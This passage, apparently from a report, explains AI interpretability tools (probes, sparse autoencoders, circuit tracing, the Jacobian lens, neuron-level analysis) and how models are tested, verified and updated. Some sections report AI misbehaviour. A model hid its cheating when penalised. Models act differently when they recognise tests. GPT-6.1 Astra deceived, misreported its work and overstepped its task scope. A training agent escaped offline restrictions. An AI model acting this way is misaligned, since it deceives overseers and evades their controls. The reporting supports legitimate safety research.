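Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but the researcher has to know beforehand which concept to look for. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

### More concepts than neurons

Researchers at first hoped to find one concept in each neuron. But in 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in Google's image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Their main explanation for it was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons.

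Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to store three concepts, which the network represents by these pairs of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, a cat-style probe for A reads 1, and the probes for B and C both read −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, it recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the probes for A and B each read only 0.5. When all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in a large body of text. But someone who studied only the first neuron would find that its activation rises for A and falls for B and C, two unrelated concepts.

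A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes in a layer's activations, converts them into a much longer list of numbers called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its loss has two parts:

loss = rebuilding error + penalty × sum of the features

The penalty pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each point in a text with a few active features. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They extracted many features that people could interpret, including one for God.

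Results on larger models were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Researchers also found that features from a network with random weights could score about as well on the usual quality measures as features from a trained one.

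Autoencoders also lost a lot of what they were supposed to describe. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model has to continue its calculation from an autoencoder's rebuilt activations at just one layer, it predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The rise in loss can look deceptively small. On the Chinchilla curve, cutting the weights and the training text by the same factor until the computing falls to a tenth raises the loss by 4%, from 1.974 to about 2.05.

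Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practice. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, they did worse than even simple baselines. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

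That December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, with Lewis Smith and other colleagues, described a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely and had turned to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and where their skills give them an advantage. They would measure their progress by experiment, which favours crude methods that catch misbehaving models over elegant ones that don't.

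### From Dallas to Austin

Features and probes can show which concepts are active in a model, but not the steps it takes from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic described in two papers in March 2025, is meant to show those steps. The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". The model might have first identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have associated Dallas with Austin directly.

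The researchers first trained a stand-in for the model's neurons. It resembled a sparse autoencoder, but it had to reproduce what each layer of neurons adds to the residual stream, using only a few active features at a time. They then ran the prompt and recorded which features were active, how much the attention mechanism drew on each position in the text, and the stand-in's errors. When the attention and errors are held fixed at these values, one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.

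The resulting diagram had thousands of links, most of them weak. After the researchers removed the weak links and grouped similar features, one path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". A weaker link went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both the route through "Texas" and the direct one.

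We can illustrate how to read such a diagram with made-up numbers. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its connection to "Austin" has a strength of 1.5, so it contributes 3. If the capital features contribute 2 and the direct link from "Dallas" contributes 1, the total for "Austin" is 6. Turning "Texas" off should halve that total, and the model might name another capital instead.

The diagram describes a stand-in and could be wrong about the model itself, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and put in the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". These results are hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state.

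IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that the same work found Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and using some of the same internal concepts in different languages. But each diagram covers only one prompt. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Because they held the model's attention patterns fixed, they also could not explain why it attended to one word rather than another.

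### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's next major tool, the Jacobian lens, takes much less computation to use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a model is in some sense ready to use at a given layer, whether or not the model ever writes them.

The method uses the same calculus as gradient descent, but for a different purpose. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream, at some middle layer, would change the numbers at the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. It depends on the text, so they average it over a thousand prompts, which leaves the effects that hold in general and not only in one context. The readout is then

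word scores = U × J × h

where h is the residual stream at the middle layer, J is the averaged table, and U is the model's own table for turning its last layer into token scores. (The full method also rescales the numbers before applying U.) An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies U directly. That works fairly well near the end of a model, but badly in earlier layers, where the numbers have not yet taken their final form.

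Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. In a test with 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens can also show longer chains of steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

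Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a probe the lens accounts for. They built probes for the unspoken middle step in 90 questions and split each probe into two parts. The part that a combination of lens directions could reproduce made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer as intended on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens directions. Most of what a probe detects can therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

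The lens also misses much of what a model does. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke its lines at about the right width while no number appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the model had to report the width or reason from it. A model may therefore be using information even when the word for it is missing from the readout.

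The lens has already given useful leads in safety work. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model fake search results, and it wrote a calm, factual summary of them. The lens showed that the model had internally marked the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Removing those words from the model's internal activity sometimes revealed hidden bad behaviour.

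Anthropic commissioned an outside assessment, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which repeated several of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts for the average. The reviewer was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that are not there. It can show the intermediate values in a calculation, but mostly not how the model computes them. The reviewer therefore recommends it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. One reader who tried the lens as a detector of hidden behaviour got a score of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that counts words, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand.

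Some of the weaknesses are technical and may not last. The original lens can identify only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that leaves the noisiest data out of the average and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

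The search for features and directions began with the belief that single neurons make no sense. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this belief was a mistake he had helped to spread.

Cammarata re-examined the cat and car neuron and proposed that it detects a single feature, a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. He then revisited the circuit that he and Olah had offered in 2020 as an example of superposition, in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the dog neurons were storing the car concept, some later part of the network would have to read it back out of them. He found that no later part does, and he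 knows of no other published example.

His experiments with image models test the theory more directly. If unrelated concepts share a neuron because a network has too few neurons, a smaller network should have more unrelated concepts per neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with architectural improvements that had become standard since the original. The small versions instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. He found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original model, but 99–100% were readable in an improved version with the same size and training data.

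Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect several different things developed through what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to apparently random strings and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that both involved words beginning with "pr".

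In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two poles, because either can be strong. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2–4%. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one job.

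The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% reported in 2023 by a similar OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on, although many people compared the two. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. A neuron counted towards the 1.7% only if the predictions closely matched its actual firing. A neuron with one main job can still fail that test, because a correct description may be too vague to predict how strongly the neuron fires. Counting poles also raises the newer figure, since a neuron with a different job in each direction counts as two clean poles.

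A fairer comparison uses the same model. Using today's tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error is about four percentage points, far too small for chance to explain the rise. But the definition changed along with the tools, and nobody has published how much of the rise is due to each.

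### Testing the descriptions

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results support Cammarata's general argument but don't check his 90% figure.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model processed text. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. This shows that most of the model's work on any one text depends on a small share of its neurons, whose strong activations are the ones people find easiest to describe. The other neurons aren't necessarily useless, because a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on the next. If Chinchilla's loss rose by 2.9%, it would predict text about as well as a model trained with a sixth of its computing. The relationship between loss and computing will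 be different for Qwen, but the comparison suggests that the weak activations together have some importance.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy because a passage about Colorado is simple to tell from one about anything else. Even a 5% error rate matters for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the second model is right about 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. The model would find 95 of the 100 but also pick out 495 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire.

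The results of two harder tests are more impressive. In the first, the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. In the second, the agents could write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions of single neurons often hold for text that nobody has tried.

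In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that they could describe a model's activity as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and had traced circuits through neurons directly. This approach would remove the need for the stand-in network in the Dallas experiment and avoid the errors it introduces.

### What counts as one meaning?

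Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while many interpretability specialists thought it was good work that others were overselling. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions, found the evidence important but pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not a like-for-like comparison.

Nanda said the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The V-shape neuron shows the difficulty, because an observer with enough imagination can find a label broad enough to cover almost any two things. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to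 make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

One way around this problem is to define a neuron's role by its effect on the rest of the model instead of by what activates it. Tigges and colleagues did this by tracing which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output. They found that most neurons have a single role, or one that far outweighs the others, though they accept that some really are polysemantic.

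Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a similar approach at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November. One neuron they studied in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The subjects are unrelated, but for both, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still do unrelated things at different moments, but it is easier to check.

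Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label, because labels for single neurons don't show what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks, so he doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

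Cammarata expects the task to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations for those connected to it. He thinks mapping a whole network may even be simpler than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the most optimistic part of this view highly speculative.

Neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without further training. This method generally performed better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had performed worse than simple probes.

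### When a model explains itself

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. There is good reason to expect this text to be informative, because models have to do much of their reasoning on the hardest problems in writing. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in its next pass through the layers.

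But the text may not match the calculation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Circuit tracing showed that one path had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5. The model had learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to add. Training can also widen the difference. When OpenAI penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

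Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives both findings as reasons for a change in his team's priorities at Anthropic, announced on 3 December. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of that behaviour has been serious, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

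Anthropic changed direction in much the same way as Google DeepMind had a year earlier, only weeks after Cammarata had argued that the original goal might be within reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do, and that no other method can yet fully replace it.

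## How can anyone check that a model does what it should?

Since nobody can yet read a whole model, its makers check it mostly by giving it inputs and judging the outputs. Programmers check most conventional software the same way. For a few programs, they have also proved mathematically that the code does what it should for every input.

### Tests and proofs for conventional software

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For the temperature program, which has to be right to within a hundredth of a degree, a programmer might test that 0 °C gives 32 °F, that 100 °C gives 212 °F and that −40 °C gives −40 °F. If someone mistypes the 32 in the conversion formula as 23, all three tests fail. Programmers on large projects have thousands of these tests and rerun them after every change.

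A program that went wrong only at 57 °C would pass all three. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* explains that most testing can show that software has defects but cannot prove that it has none. Formal verification can, because a proof covers every permitted input. Engineers write the specification and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before it.

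The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in 2009, when Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, completed a proof. The proof established that 7,500 of the lines of C always follow an abstract description of how the kernel should behave, which means, for example, that the kernel will never crash. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of C it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, roughly 12 of them on verification.

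*seL4*, the team's published account, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs now run to 1.3 million lines, and the verified properties have not been violated since 2009.

Few programs have such a proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described seL4 as still the only general-purpose kernel with so complete a proof. CompCert, a compiler for C, has a similar proof. Researchers used six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code. According to seL4's page on its proofs, in early 2011 CompCert's latest version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find such an error.

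### AI makes proofs cheaper

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of verification. He argued that it doesn't matter how many mistakes a model makes when writing proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Within months, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) described using AI to help prove that cryptographic code in commercial use was correct. The verification company Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with a proof that the translation was faithful. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that this took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

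Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Working with Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications and proved that the code meets them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

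These proofs are much longer than seL4's but establish much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits the code will not crash or misuse memory, but it could still return a wrong answer. The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

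A proof also doesn't protect against faults in whatever the verified code runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger known as kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof did not cover that runtime. Errors in the checker itself are less of a worry because people have written Lean's checker in several programming languages and can compare the results, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

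As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification takes up more of the work. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before any AI can verify it. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was meant to follow. When the model had to work out the rule from the code, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20 by review and 21 by attempting proofs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

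### A specification that no machine runs

The makers of large models write their specifications in ordinary language. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It covers, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when the user and the developer disagree. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The January 2026 version is about 23,000 words long and mostly explains values and the reasons for them, with a short list of things Claude must never do. Claude is meant to weigh many considerations and use its judgement. A proof checker can't use instructions like these, although a person can understand them.

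The companies use these documents to produce training material. OpenAI has trained models to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering. Anthropic has Claude write conversations in which the constitution matters and rank possible answers by how well they fit it. Changing the constitution would not change a finished model's behaviour until somebody trained the model again.

To measure compliance, testers take one statement from the document, write prompts it applies to, and collect the model's replies. A second model, the judge, then checks whether each reply complies with the statement. In 2025 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford tested 16 models from six companies this way, using more than 100 statements from the companies' own guidelines. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

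Ambiguous wording in a specification also makes compliance hard to check. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one good principle against another, such as fairness against profit. Twelve leading models gave clearly different kinds of answer to over 70,000 of them. When the team checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the cases where the models disagreed most. Three AI judges often disagreed about what counted as a violation. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A measured compliance rate therefore depends partly on who interprets the specification, which is not true of a numerical requirement such as "within a hundredth of a degree".

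### What people can prove about a network

It can still be possible to prove something about a model whose weights were learned. The trained temperature model, F = 1.796C + 31.98, fails the original specification because it is about 0.4 degrees off at the boiling point. But one line of algebra is enough to prove that it is within half a degree of the correct value for every input from −100 °C to 100 °C.

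The bends in a neural network make this harder. Researchers usually try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

output = max(0, 2x − 1) − 2 × max(0, 3x − 3)

Suppose x is the brightness of a picture, and an output above 0.5 means the network recognises a stop sign. At x = 1 the output is 1. The task is to prove that the output stays above 0.5 for every brightness from 0.9 to 1.1.

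A quick method bounds each neuron's output separately. The first neuron's output is between 0.8 and 1.2 over this range, and the second's is between 0 and 0.3. The worst combination is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, so the method fails to prove the property. But that combination cannot occur, because the first neuron's output is lowest at x = 0.9 and the second's is highest at x = 1.1. An exact method splits the range at x = 1, where the second neuron starts to respond. Below 1 the output is 2x − 1, which is at least 0.8. Above 1 it is 5 − 4x, which is at least 0.6. The network therefore recognises the sign over the whole range.

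Each neuron with a bend inside the range can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Verification programs avoid most of this splitting by using tighter estimates, and their developers have competed every year since 2020. VGG-16, an image classifier, is among the largest networks in recent competitions. It has 138 million weights, while Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many. The best programs have proved some of the properties tested on VGG-16, which cover changes ranging from a single altered pixel to slight alterations across the whole picture.

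More computing power alone would not close that gap, because it is unclear what to prove for text. Slightly darkening an image of a stop sign should not change how a model labels it, but a change as small as adding "not" to a question often should change the answer. And a proof that a model always gives the same answer to similar questions would not show that the answer is right.

People can already prove some things about very large models when they can state the property exactly. One such property is which model produced a reply. A customer who pays for one model might get replies from a cheaper one and have no way to tell. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that gives the customer a cryptographic proof that a reply came from a particular set of weights. On a model with 400 billion weights, checking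 the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model. The proof covers only the arithmetic, so a false or harmful reply can have a valid proof too.

Engineers can also verify the conventional code around a model. If an agent can open files only through a small program that checks its permissions, a proof about that program holds regardless of the model's weights. The proof can guarantee that the agent never opens the payroll files, but not that it summarizes other files honestly.

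### What a passed test is worth

For most of a model's behaviour, then, its makers have only tests, and these give weaker assurance than tests of conventional software. One reason is the number of possible inputs. With GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The temperature program also accepts more inputs than anyone could try, but a programmer can tell from its one line of code that it treats 57 °C exactly like 56 °C. For larger programs, standard tools list the lines of code that no test has reached. A language model performs much the same multiplications for every prompt, so a list like this would not show testers what they have missed.

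Testers can still estimate how often a model fails. If they draw 3,000 requests at random from real use and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests fail. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail nearly a million times daily. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a billion requests fail, the testers would need about three billion requests without a failure. The estimate also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones tested, but someone attacking the model will look for unusual requests that make it fail.

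A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

That year OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, trained OpenAI's o3 to read and apply a short specification against deception. Covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the trained model more often wrote that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

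Conventional software can detect tests too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. People had deliberately written the instructions for this, and researchers later found them in the cars' control units. Nobody wrote an instruction for o3 to behave differently during tests, so researchers had no such instruction to find.

### Eighty answers to one question

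A model's tokens are usually chosen at random, but it is easy to make the program always take the most probable one instead. Even then, the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, asked 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers.

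All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Two possible next tokens must have had almost equal scores, so a tiny numerical difference could change which one scored higher. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the answers can differ more from there.

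The difference comes from rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

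The wording of a language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose thousands of parallel parts may finish in a different order each time. The researchers found that this was not the cause, because the operations that a language model uses give identical results when repeated on identical inputs.

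The researchers rewrote the operations so that numbers are added in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it, though the researchers had done little to optimise the fix.

A neural network can give the same answer to the same question every time, but engineers let its answers vary, mostly for speed. Repeatable answers let testers reproduce a failure and compare two versions of a model without noise. They help much less with untested inputs, because a model that always gives the same answer to one question may still give a bad answer to a slightly different one.

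### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because of the model's results in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

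The tests found a serious fault before the public had the model, but they did not work like unit tests, where a single wrong answer is a failure. Astra had also improved in that it gave up on difficult tasks less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A developer who asks an agent to get a program working wants both, but no specification lists every obstacle the agent may get round without asking, so OpenAI had to judge how much overstepping was too much.

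OpenAI also had to find out why the new version was worse. When a new version of a conventional program fails a test that the old one passed, engineers can go back through the code changes until they find the one that caused the failure. OpenAI could see what Astra had done wrong, but it still planned to investigate the cause, and it could choose how to retrain or restrict the model only after that investigation.

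Tests can miss problems, so OpenAI also monitors its models while they run. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

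## By which methods can a released model be changed, and how well do they work?

Engineers can fix a fault in a conventional program by changing the lines that cause it, but a trained model has no line that holds a given behaviour. Suppose someone wants the temperature converter to give 60 °F at 10 °C, instead of 50 °F, without changing any other answer. In the conventional program, a programmer can add a line that returns 60 when the input is 10. The trained model, F = 1.796C + 31.98, has only two weights, w (1.796) and b (31.98), and every answer depends on both. If gradient descent runs on the single pair 10 °C and 60 °F until the answer is right, w rises to about 2.79 and b to about 32.08. The model then converts 100 °C, the boiling point of water, to 311 °F, about 100 degrees higher than before.

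A large network can make more exceptions, because its nonlinearities let it treat some inputs differently from others. But each weight contributes to many behaviours. Developers therefore have a range of methods, several of which leave the weights unchanged.

### Why most models do not learn from use

If a user corrects a chatbot, it may do better for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of the text it is continuing. But most released models have fixed weights, so the next conversation starts with the same weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large steps before release, and praise in a chat does not change them.

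One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it trains on something new, much as the temperature model lost the boiling point. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. Another obstacle is the work of checking a changed model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released file of weights accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to those exact weights.

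People at the leading laboratories have disagreed about how hard continual learning, or learning after release, will be. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei thought it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is a serious bottleneck. Continual learning may also be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* criticises laboratories for throwing away their most valuable data, but also gives the opposing argument. A new employee may need six months to become useful, and if a model could hold six months of experience in the text it reads, nobody would have to change its weights.

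Some experimental systems update their weights while in use. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one that trains parts of itself to predict a long text as it reads it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that trains a model on its own recent attempts while it works. The model forgot less and carried more over to later tasks than when it was given its experience only as text in the prompt, but the team tested this on a single task.

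*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that the right kind of update depends on the kind of change. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but then did worse on later ones. Online reinforcement learning worked best for facts that had changed, but errors in the reward easily disrupted it.

### Changing what surrounds the model

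The quickest change is to the system prompt. A developer rewrites a few sentences, and every later request includes them, which takes a little extra computing each time. This can change a model's tone, its rules or the facts available to it, but it cannot add an ability the model lacks. The model may also fail to follow the new instructions.

Developers can also add a filter without changing the model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes filters and prompt changes as controls on the deployed system, because the weights still hold whatever the model learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that determined attackers also find ways past filters.

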